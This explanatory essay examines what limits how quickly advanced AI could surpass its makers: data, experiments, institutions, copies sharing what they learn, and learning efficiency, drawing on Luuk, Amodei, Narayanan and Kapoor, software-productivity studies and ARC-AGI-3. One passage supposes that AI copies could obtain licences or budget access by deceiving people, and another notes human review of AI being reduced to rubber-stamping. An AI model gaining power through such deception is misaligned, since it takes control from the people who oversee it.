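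The size of the spread is only one of two things that determine how long the transition lasts. Suppose people's intelligence ranges from 80 to 120 on some scale, and their techne from 10 to 1,000.

| Machine gains per year | Time to pass everyone in intelligence | Time to pass everyone in techne |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 years | 99 years |
| 1,000 points | about 2 weeks | about 1 year |

With these invented numbers, the wider spread makes the transition about 25 times as long in every row. But whether it takes a century or a year depends on how quickly the machine improves, which we can't infer from the variation among humans.

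The distinction is more useful for showing where a machine's gains would come from. Some artefacts are software, which an AI could start using within seconds of receiving a copy. Others are telescopes, factories and hospitals, which people must build and give it access to. A system's techne could therefore rise very quickly in programming and slowly in surgery, even if its intelligence did not change.

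### A world too large to learn in advance

A system that could improve its predictions by rewriting itself might be able to skip much of this learning. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2017) argues that such self-improvement has strict limits. He models an AI as a reasoner that starts with some hypotheses and weights each one by how well it predicts the data. Rewriting its code can help a clumsy reasoner make better use of the data it has, but can't give it new data. Likewise, improving her methods wouldn't help the mechanic who has only nineteen yes-or-no tests. Benthall concludes that people worried about self-improving AI should focus on policy on data access and storage. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard also holds that a machine's growth depends on its interaction with the world.

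Yudkowsky accepts that such a limit exists, but he thinks human scientists are extremely far below it. Benthall's argument doesn't rule this out. If people learn only a small part of what they could from their data, a machine could improve a great deal by reasoning better before it needed any new data. A system that can act can also collect more data, though how quickly depends on its tools and on how long the results take.

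In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) give a different reason why learning can't all happen beforehand. They hypothesize that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, the system acting in it. The agent can't observe everything relevant, and it couldn't store the right action for every situation even if someone worked them all out. It has to rely on approximations and, in their view, keep learning as its circumstances change.

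A hospital is a big world in this sense. A new doctor may know everything in the medical textbooks, but she doesn't know this ward's patients, which of the two scanners gives blurry images, or which consultant answers the phone at night. By the time she has learned all this, some of it is out of date. A superintelligent doctor would have the same problem at first, because its training data could not include future patients.

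The world is too big for any mind to learn completely. This is a strong argument against the idea of a mind that needs no further learning, but a weaker one against AI overtaking people, because people have to keep learning too. A human doctor, for example, has to learn new things every week. If an AI learns them in a tenth of the time, the need to keep learning may even give it an advantage.

### Why Archimedes didn't discover relativity

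The research scientist Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that genius can't replace missing knowledge, and gives Archimedes as an example. Archimedes worked out the surface area and volume of the sphere, found the law of the lever and laid some of the foundations of integral calculus. He was plausibly about as intelligent as Leibniz or Einstein, yet he didn't discover relativity, derive the normal distribution (the bell curve) or prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

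Luuk thinks Archimedes didn't discover relativity because he lacked the prerequisites. On a scale from 0 for prehistoric knowledge to 1,000 for the discovery of relativity, Luuk places Archimedes at roughly 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. The numbers are illustrative. Einstein had 50 steps left, while Archimedes had 850. The steps Archimedes was missing included algebraic notation, the full calculus, extensive observations of the planets, and the Michelson–Morley experiment, which found no sign that the Earth's motion changes the speed of light. Luuk thinks a superintelligence would be in the same situation and couldn't, for example, get from classical mechanics to quantum field theory without evidence to guide it.

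Archimedes, however, had only one lifetime of about 75 years. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast could fit the 2,100 years between his death and Einstein's first paper on relativity into about eleven weeks. That might be enough for some of the missing steps, because notation, calculus and the geometry of curved spaces require no observations. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't require any either. Luuk calls mathematics the uncontroversial exception to his claim that knowledge needs experimental confirmation, so his mathematical examples show that Archimedes had too little time and too few colleagues, not that reasoning was the wrong tool.

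The argument does hold up well for the observations Archimedes would have needed. However fast he thought, Mars would still have taken almost two years to orbit the Sun, and he would still have needed precise optical instruments to compare the speed of light in different directions.

The other difference is that Archimedes had no library that contained the missing results. The scholars he corresponded with in Alexandria didn't have calculus either. Einstein also started at 0, but he got to 950 by the age of 26 because other people had already taken those steps and written them down. An Archimedes born in 1879 could have read the same books and perhaps been ready at about the same age.

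So the example applies mainly to knowledge that nobody has yet. *Limits to Learning* similarly distinguishes imitation, which is fast, from the slower trial and error that begins when there is nothing left to imitate, and uses this to explain why most child prodigies don't become great innovators. They may reach the limits of existing knowledge at 15 instead of 25, but from there everyone moves slowly. A new AI could likewise quickly absorb what its makers have recorded and then slow down abruptly.

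Having to learn first would matter less than it seems if the aim is only to outdo the system's makers. A system that began where they are now would only have to get a little ahead of them. On Luuk's scale, Einstein was only 50 steps from relativity, and those steps took him past every other physicist of his time.

### What a system knows before it starts

Developers already train language models on much of what people have written down, so a model starts with more facts about medicine, law and chemistry than any single person has. The ignorant newcomer in Hanson's account of the debate may therefore be the wrong picture. Luuk's definition of starting knowledge allows for this by including everything a system can read with the access its operators first give it. Reading the open web requires no experiments and needn't take long.

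Sutskever called the amount of pre-training data staggering and said that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction as much. In his view the 15-year-old knows much less than a model but somehow knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make some of the mistakes that models make. Present systems are almost the reverse of the one he hopes to build, since they know a great deal but, he thinks, generalize far worse than people. But a developer could train a better learner on the same data, and it would then start with the knowledge of a graduate who has read every textbook rather than that of a schoolchild.

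This could shorten the wait considerably. In the earlier illustration, starting at 90 instead of 0 cut it from 12.5 years to 1.25.

A well-read system may not be close to 90, because facts on a page are only part of what a job requires. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist said her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a system to do it would be easy. Patel thought, in effect, that both had a point but that the reply missed why employers value people, who pick up such skills without anyone having to build a special training process for each small part of the job.

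The biologist's skill is an example of knowledge a library may not contain. Books describe macrophages, but they contain little about how the cells look on slides made with one laboratory's own stains and microscope. Even a small gap like this can matter a lot, depending on how often the work requires the missing knowledge. Suppose a job draws on 100 pieces of knowledge and a new system has 98 of them. If each missing piece is needed once a year, the system is useful from the first day. But if one of them is the ability to recognize the cells, and every task begins with that, the system can't do the job until it has learned to recognize them.

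Practice can similarly make exam results misleading. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and one who does very well after 100 hours. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that AI models resemble the first. If he is right, a system's exam results overstate how much of its starting knowledge it can use in a new setting. The comparison doesn't show whether developers can fix this or how well current systems learn on the job, which are empirical questions.

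### Copies that share what they learn

Even a system with a lot to learn wouldn't have to learn it alone, since its developers could pool the experience of many copies, as Drexler observed. Patel suggested to Sutskever that this could lead to superintelligence. Copies of a single model could each learn a different job, across every part of the economy, and the developer could then combine what they had learned into one model that could do every job, which no human can do. Patel pointed out that this wouldn't require the AI to improve its own software.

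A system of AI copies could be far more capable than any person, at least in breadth, even if each copy had only human capacity. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs and each takes six months to learn. One person would need 500 years to learn them all. A thousand copies learning at exactly the human rate would need six months, plus whatever time it takes to combine what they learned. Every copy could then do all 1,000 jobs, including those of a plumber, a tax lawyer and a radiographer.

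Copying a trained system is easy, but combining what different copies have learned may be harder. Developers have to merge the changes from each copy without losing any, or collect the records from all the copies and train a new version on them. Patel's route depends on a method that does this reliably for a thousand jobs.

Sutskever thought that very rapid economic growth was possible in such a world, but hard to predict, because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds. He also expected AI companies to specialize. If one company had put a great deal of computing power and experience into becoming superb at litigation, others wouldn't want to put in the same amount to catch up. Patel objected that one company with a sufficiently good learner could assign a copy to every job. Sutskever called the objection valid and said only that his strong intuition was otherwise.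 Patel's argument is stronger unless there is a reason to think that copies would be expensive or difficult to merge.

Copies help much less when lessons have to be learned in order. Many skills and discoveries build on earlier ones, and Luuk argues that this limits what researchers can gain by working in parallel (his simulations include the same restriction). Suppose a system has to learn 1,000 lessons and each takes a day. It can learn 900 of them in any order, but it must learn the other 100 in sequence because each depends on the one before.

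| Copies | Days to learn all 1,000 lessons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 |

With ten copies, one works through the chain while the other nine learn 100 independent lessons each, and all of them finish on the same day. Adding another 990 copies would not shorten the course, because the chain can't be divided among them. If the whole course were a chain, even a second copy would not help.

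Adding copies may also bring diminishing returns before the chain becomes the limit. When Patel asked what the world would gain from a million copies of Sutskever, Sutskever said he wasn't sure how much they would add, since research needs people who think differently from one another. He believes today's language models resemble one another because developers pre-train them on much the same data. Identical copies might all try the same promising idea and miss the same alternative. Copies that had spent a year in different jobs would presumably be more varied.

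Copies can still shorten a chain if its links involve guesswork. If each link has ten possible answers, only one of which works, and each test takes a day, a lone learner trying answers in random order needs five and a half days per link on average, or 550 days for a chain of 100 links. Ten copies testing all ten answers at once would finish in 100 days, as would a single reasoner who always picked the right answer first. More copies or more intelligence would reduce this further only if they found a faster test or a way to skip some tests.

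## The case that experiments and institutions set the pace

A system could know everything its makers know and still spend most of its time waiting for a chemical reaction to finish, a patient to recover, or a committee to meet. Some writers think these waits, more than thinking or learning, determine how soon a very capable system gets results.

Suppose a project takes a human team 100 days. The team thinks for 40 days and waits for 60, because it runs 20 tests one after another and each takes three days. A better system then takes over and makes three improvements:

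| | Days of thinking | Days of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| System thinks 100 times as fast | 0.4 | 60 | 60.4 |
| It also needs only half the tests | 0.4 | 30 | 30.4 |
| It also runs the tests ten at a time | 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 |

Thinking a hundred times as fast makes the project only about 1.7 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast thinker would save just ten more hours, because the 60 days of waiting would remain. This is an example of what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. Needing fewer tests shortens the project more, and running them side by side shortens it the most.

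If each test depends on the result of the one before, the tests can't run at the same time and the project still takes 30.4 days. Running ten tests at once also requires ten sets of equipment, which someone has to buy or build. So a person who knows only that a system thinks 100 times as fast can't say whether it will finish in two months or half a week.

### A model of how much intelligence helps

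Luuk, who used Archimedes to argue that genius can't replace missing knowledge, also built a mathematical model of how much intelligence can speed up discovery. In the model, an agent faces a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. A share r of the pool is productive, which means that adopting the hypothesis would improve what the agent can do. The agent's intelligence is a number b between 0 and 1, the chance that it picks out a productive hypothesis at once. Otherwise it picks at random, and then it succeeds with probability r. Therefore

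chance of success per test = b + (1 − b) × r

A test takes the same time whoever runs it, so a better agent's advantage is the ratio of the two chances. For an agent with b = 0.9 and another with b = 0.1, it works out like this:

| Productive share of the pool | Success per test, b = 0.9 | Success per test, b = 0.1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | about 1.7 times |
| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.109 | about 8.3 times |

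A poor chooser often succeeds by luck when half the hypotheses are productive. Luck hardly helps when only one in a hundred is, so the better chooser's advantage comes close to the ratio of the two intelligence levels, 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. The advantage can't exceed 9 even if productive hypotheses become rarer still, so Luuk concludes that this ratio caps the speed-up however difficult the task is.

Luuk also sees a dilemma here for people who expect a fast takeoff. The better agent needs 1.05 tests per success on average in the easy pool and 1.11 in the hard one, so its pace barely changes. Its advantage grows because the weaker agent slows down, from 1.8 tests per success to 9.2. A large advantage therefore suggests a hard problem. In the physical world, hard problems tend to need slow tests, so an agent could be nine times as fast as its makers and still take years to solve one.

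To see how this works over a whole course of discovery, Luuk ran a simulation with 100 real hypotheses. The agent could test some of them only after confirming others, and the value of each could depend on which others the agent had adopted. Most scenarios also included duds, hypotheses that could never lead to any improvement. Luuk tried five levels of intelligence in six scenarios, with 100 runs of each combination, and measured how long the agent took to make every gain it could find. These are the average times in four of the scenarios:

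| Scenario | b = 0.1 | b = 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9 over 0.1 | Perfect chooser (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts with 70% of the knowledge, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times | 11.4 |
| Same start, three duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times | 11.7 |
| Agent starts with 10%, nine duds per real hypothesis, digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times | 9.4 |
| Same start and duds, physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times | 902 |

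The other two scenarios added required waits for permission at ten of the steps. The waits cut the advantage to 2.8 times in the digital setting and 5.5 times in the physical one, because a fixed wait takes up a larger share of a fast agent's time than of a slow agent's.

In the physical setting, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. It ran about nine tests in each setting, so nearly all of the gap comes from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes 100 units and a digital test takes 1. The result illustrates how much slow tests can delay a very intelligent agent, but it isn't evidence that real tests are that slow.

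### How far the model can be trusted

The ceiling of 9 also comes from the assumptions. Luuk chose the values 0.9 and 0.1 and didn't measure them in any person or machine. If the weaker agent chose entirely at random (b = 0), there would be no ceiling. The advantage of the agent with b = 0.9 would be about 90 times when one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, and about 900,000 times when one in a million is. The largest advantage over an agent that Luuk included that chose almost at random was 82 times, but the pool held at most 1,000 hypotheses, so even that agent finished its search after about 800 tests.

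Human experts don't choose at random, so it is reasonable to set b above 0, but less reasonable to keep it at 0.1 however large the pool gets. A chemist might pick a promising compound out of a hundred on the first attempt one time in ten. She could hardly do as well with all the drug-like molecules that might exist, which an estimate Luuk cites puts at about 10³³. If human judgement gets worse as the pool grows and a machine's doesn't, the machine's advantage can be far greater than 9.

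Each test in the model also gives a yes or no about a single hypothesis, so Luuk's agents can't run tests like the mechanic's, which ruled out half of the remaining causes at a time. Luuk replies that richer tests would add little, since the perfect chooser already needs close to the smallest possible number of tests. But that minimum holds only if each test can confirm just one hypothesis. If an experiment could confirm three at once, three experiments might replace nine.

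Luuk calls the fixed length of a test the model's strongest assumption and acknowledges that a superintelligent system might find faster methods. Luuk thinks the delay would remain, because researchers have to check a new method before they can rely on it. That is true, but they have to check each method only once. If they spend 100 days validating a method that cuts each later test from ten days to one, then after a dozen tests it will have saved more time than the validation took.

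Running tests in parallel doesn't help when each test depends on the one before, as in the chain of lessons. Luuk adds that some outcomes take years to appear. In the simulation, though, agents test one hypothesis at a time even when many are available, which rules out the parallel testing that cut the 100-day project from 30.4 days to 3.4. The simulation is most convincing for work in which each experiment depends on the last.

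### What would limit a country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more optimistic version of the argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. He rejects both the view that such a system would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little.

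He suggests thinking about intelligence as economists think about labour or capital, by asking how much an extra unit helps while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence helps little once something else is in short supply. Amodei lists five things that might be:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
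- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some things are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could forecast the motion of three bodies under gravity only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
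- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects these factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but expects most of them to weaken as it finds ways around them. A system that has to wait for animal experiments this year might develop a way to learn the same things from cells in a dish. It could also help build a larger accelerator or design a better system of clinical trials. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a similar argument about data. Its author looked hard for a shortage of training data that would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating. He or she expects data to slow the explosion but doubts that it would prevent it.

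Amodei's main example is biology, a field he worked in. He estimates that more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks a lack of ingenuity limits the rate of these discoveries more than experiments do. The same few people often make several of them, frequently on small projects that nobody thought promising. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes.

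The CRISPR case only partly supports him. Biologists spent some of those 25 years doing the experiments needed to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria. CRISPR's importance is also easier to see now that people have made use of it. A researcher in 1990 would have had thousands of odd facts about bacteria to choose from.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year but open to the idea of 1,000 years in 5 to 10, even though that would need at least the same hundredfold rate. His reason is that experiments impose a minimum delay but don't limit how many projects can run at once. If a major advance needs four successive rounds of experiments that take six months each, it will take at least two years, however many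 laboratories work on it. But over ten years, enough laboratories could complete many such advances, including some that build on earlier ones.

Amodei argues that better drugs would shorten clinical trials. Many trials are long because the drugs barely work, so researchers have to follow many patients to detect any benefit. As a rule, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. A system with greater capacity could therefore shorten even the wait for regulators by designing drugs whose benefits are easier to judge, though slow side effects would still take as long to appear.

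Critics have challenged the estimate as both too high and too low. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on an economics blog, agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress because it treats human imperfections and existing laws and institutions as tighter constraints. A participant in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei describes AIs about as clever as the best humans, only faster and more numerous, and gives no reason for progress to stop there. Amodei had addressed this in a footnote, saying he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but with less effect than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit it. This answer is reasonable where those factors are fixed, as with the growth of a cell, but weaker where a smarter system would need fewer experiments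 or could devise quicker ones.

In a later essay about risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI and says that AI at that level is what raises concerns for civilization. Evidently he doesn't think slow experiments would make such a system harmless.

### From a working system to widespread use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that organizations will impose the longest delays. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, as electricity did. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Adoption follows when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. A review in the online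 law journal Jotwell gives an example from legal research. Creating the next large language model is invention, using it in a better legal research tool is innovation, and convincing large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

Electricity shows how long the later steps can take. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners who installed it saw no great gains until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. They learned what worked by experiment, in one industry after another.

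Narayanan and Kapoor expect even more delay where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. A more capable developer might have spotted that mistake before the tool reached hospitals. Other mistakes may show up only in use, and a hospital that adopts a tool cautiously is then running a kind of experiment that can reveal them.

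AlphaZero improved by playing games against itself, which took only hours. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but a company can't safely let a car try difficult roads until it has done well on easier ones, and that process has taken more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organization knows isn't written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

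In these examples, some delays slow an AI's gains in capability and others slow only its adoption. A self-driving car that can't practise on busy roads learns more slowly, so caution holds back its capability. But a legal research tool that already works is just as capable when law firms are slow to buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case for slow impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Most of their case is therefore compatible with an AI that surpasses its makers very quickly but has few customers for years.

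Some customers have already adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has since become routine among software developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 70% of developers said in 2026 that they used AI every day.

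The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once said that people should stop training radiologists, as the magazine Prospect recalled nine years later in a sympathetic reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than when he said it, and Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. Slow institutions may be the reason, or it may be that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, in which case the models weren't yet capable of replacing anyone.

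Two other replies doubt that past technologies are a good guide. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that safety and human organizations slow diffusion, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate how much AI could change. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what they would do if machines took over mental work too. This matters for speed because factories could not make good use of electricity until people worked out how. A sufficiently capable AI could work out much of this itself, although builders would still have to remodel the factories.

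### Intelligence and the power to act

Narayanan and Kapoor also question how much an AI's intelligence would matter. They are more interested in power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Like Jebari and Lundborg, they think people have gained power mostly through better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it. They make an exception for games such as chess, where machines are so fast that a human partner can do little better than defer to them.

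Narayanan and Kapoor expect few other exceptions. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction could hold even if AI became extremely persuasive in general. For example, they don't count an experiment in which an AI persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often do that willingly.

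Speed is a problem for the comparison with AI-assisted humans, because a person with access to everything an AI adviser writes still has to read it. If the adviser produces a thousand pages a day, either the pair works at the person's reading speed or the person approves pages unread. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this difficulty. They say that requiring a human to approve every action either turns the human into a rubber stamp or makes the system lose out to a less safe competitor, and they prefer audits and monitoring.

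Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, gives a different reason why greater intelligence might not bring power quickly. He argues that people become powerful mostly because others trust, obey and work with them. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, he says, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which produced many people like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to win through ordinary competition, rather than one AI to outthink everybody.

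A reader replied that humans have to bring many different people together to do anything large, whereas an AI could run thousands of nearly identical copies that share its goals. That would give the AI a cooperative workforce from the first day, but not a licence to practise medicine or access to a government's budget, because those depend on people outside the workforce. The copies could earn both in time or get them by deception, and how long that took would depend partly on how carefully people guarded them. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize writers who skip this stage and treat AGI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

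### What happened when programmers got faster

Software development allows a partial test of these ideas, because AI already does much of the writing and each later stage leaves a record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how much the two produced. With tools that include autonomous agents, they estimate the following effects:

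| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for approval) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. An elasticity of 0 would mean that neither can replace the other, as with planes and pilots, and higher values mean easier replacement.

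A simplified calculation shows how tight a limit 0.25 is. If code and human effort have equal weight in a single stage, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises that stage's output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

Some of the gap may have other explanations. Developers may now put more into each release, which wouldn't appear in a count of releases. Some of the additional code may also be unnecessary. Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly, and their data don't cover software that companies write for internal use.

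He and colleagues studied a company of that kind, a mid-sized software firm, from the inside. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the firm paid for unlimited use of AI tools. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of that rise came from company-wide changes, and the researchers' main estimate of the increase due to AI itself is 1.46 times.

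The gain took time even with the tools available. Pull requests increased by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising. In one analysis, the effect was about 1.5 times after three months and 2 times after nine. Developers may have been learning to use the tools, but the tools also improved over those months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two. The gain was also larger in newer projects (44%) than in those started before 2022 (12%). Factory owners similarly got little use from electricity in buildings laid out for another source of power.

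The company's pull requests more than tripled in number while its human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company dealt with this mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed, because most of the additional ones were approvals without a comment.

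A company can therefore remove a human bottleneck within months if it lets machines take over the checking. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, though they warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. A company willing to take that risk can decide to speed up review, which it can't do with a cell culture that needs two weeks to grow.

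Automatic review can also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) follows GitHub projects that adopted an AI reviewer. At first, people submitted more changes than in comparable projects without one, and later they submitted fewer. Bots submitted more and larger changes than before. But changes that people wrote and the AI reviewed tended to be merged sooner.

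After a company releases software, people still have to start using it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, with sharp increases on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. The researchers couldn't tell whether the additional apps were poor or people needed more time to discover them. Better AI could improve the apps, but people would still need time to discover them.

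## How much practice AI systems need to learn something new

Some people expect AI to outdo its makers almost at once, while others think it must learn first. They disagree about learning efficiency, or how little practice a system needs to acquire a skill. If a system that reasons better than its makers also needs far less practice than they do, having to learn first won't delay it for long. If it needs a thousand times as much practice, it can still learn quickly where each attempt takes little time, but it will learn very slowly where each attempt takes a week.

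### Millions of games in a few hours

Two programs from Google DeepMind, AlphaGo Zero (2017) and AlphaZero (2018), show that a system can learn quickly even if it needs a lot of practice. Both became superhuman within hours or days by playing against themselves, but they needed millions of games. A person who played ten games a day would take about 270 years to play one million.

AlphaZero learned in far less time than any person, but it needed far more games. It could play that many so quickly because a computer can play and score a game by itself and can run many games at once. If a game takes one minute and 10,000 games run side by side, a million games take 100 minutes. Renting twice as many computers would halve the time, but the number of games and the bill would stay roughly the same.

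If the same learner worked on the chemist's problem and had to wait six days for each result, a million trials in a row would take more than 16,000 years. A thousand laboratories could cut that to about 16 years if no trial depended on another laboratory's result and someone paid for them all. AlphaZero is good evidence that a machine can overtake people quickly when trials are fast and cheap, but it gives little reason to expect the same in chemistry.

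AI systems need so much practice partly because of how reinforcement learning usually works, which Sutskever described in his interview with Patel. A system works on a problem, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of steps, and learns nothing until it proposes a solution. It then gets a grade, and training uses that grade to adjust every step that led to the solution. If the grade is only pass or fail, it provides at most one bit of information on average, however long the attempt took.

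People often get feedback much sooner. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she made a mistake, without having to finish the game. Researchers call this kind of running estimate of how well things are going a value function. A system with a good one could notice after a thousand steps that its approach to a maths problem was hopeless, and learn not to start that way again. Sutskever thinks that teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because they sense immediately how badly they are driving. He expects value functions to make training more efficient, although he thinks systems could reach the same results without them, only more slowly. (AlphaZero had a value function too, but it had to learn it from the same millions of games.)

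### A child's words and evolution's head start

Language models also learn from far more material than people do, as Sutskever pointed out. A child who heard people talking at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day, with no pauses, would hear about 790 million words by the age of 15, which is far more than any real child hears. A model trained on a trillion words gets over 1,200 times as many.

This comparison is unfair to the model in some ways. Much of its training data goes towards a breadth of knowledge that no 15-year-old has. The child also learns from what she sees and touches, which a count of words leaves out. Sutskever doubts that these differences explain the whole gap. He is fairly sure that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and hadn't seen much variety.

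A stronger objection, which Sutskever raises himself, is that evolution gave the child a head start. He thinks there is a good case that evolution helped us a lot with vision, hearing and movement, because our ancestors depended on them for hundreds of millions of years. If so, the five-year-old didn't learn to see cars from a few years of experience alone. Chollet's definition of intelligence allows for this by rating a learner lower, other things being equal, if it started with more knowledge.

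Sutskever replies that people also learn mathematics and programming well, though hardly anyone did either until recently. Evolution can't have prepared us for programming in particular, so he infers that people have some better general way of learning.

I don't think this completely removes evolution from the explanation, because a better general way of learning presumably evolved too.

Programming also draws on older abilities, such as language and following a chain of causes. But the reply suggests that human efficiency doesn't come only from inherited facts about the world, which makes it more likely that developers could build a machine that learns as efficiently without repeating evolution. Sutskever takes the existence of people as proof that efficient learning is possible, but he cautions that human neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make them harder to match.

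### Counting moves in an unfamiliar game

One way to test Sutskever's view that models generalize far worse than people is to give both the same unfamiliar task and count the actions each needs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built such a test and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The test consists of small computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what these controls do or how to win. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. Nothing changes between moves, so a player can think for as long as it needs.

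Players use some actions to find out how a game works and others to carry out a plan. The foundation counts both kinds the first time a player tries the game. It treats the result as a measure of learning efficiency, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states. Reasoning and other internal operations don't count as actions.

To see how people do, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. An AI system then earns

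credit for a level = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. A system that also takes 20 gets full credit. One that takes 40 gets only 25%, a steep penalty for exploration that *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also points out. At 100 actions the credit is down to 4%, and the foundation stops the attempt there to save money. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that matches people on the first three and fails the other two scores 40%.

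A system that would have understood a level after 120 actions therefore gets the same score of zero as one that would never have understood it. A middling score such as 30% is also ambiguous, because the system could have finished every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as people, or matched them on some levels and failed the rest.

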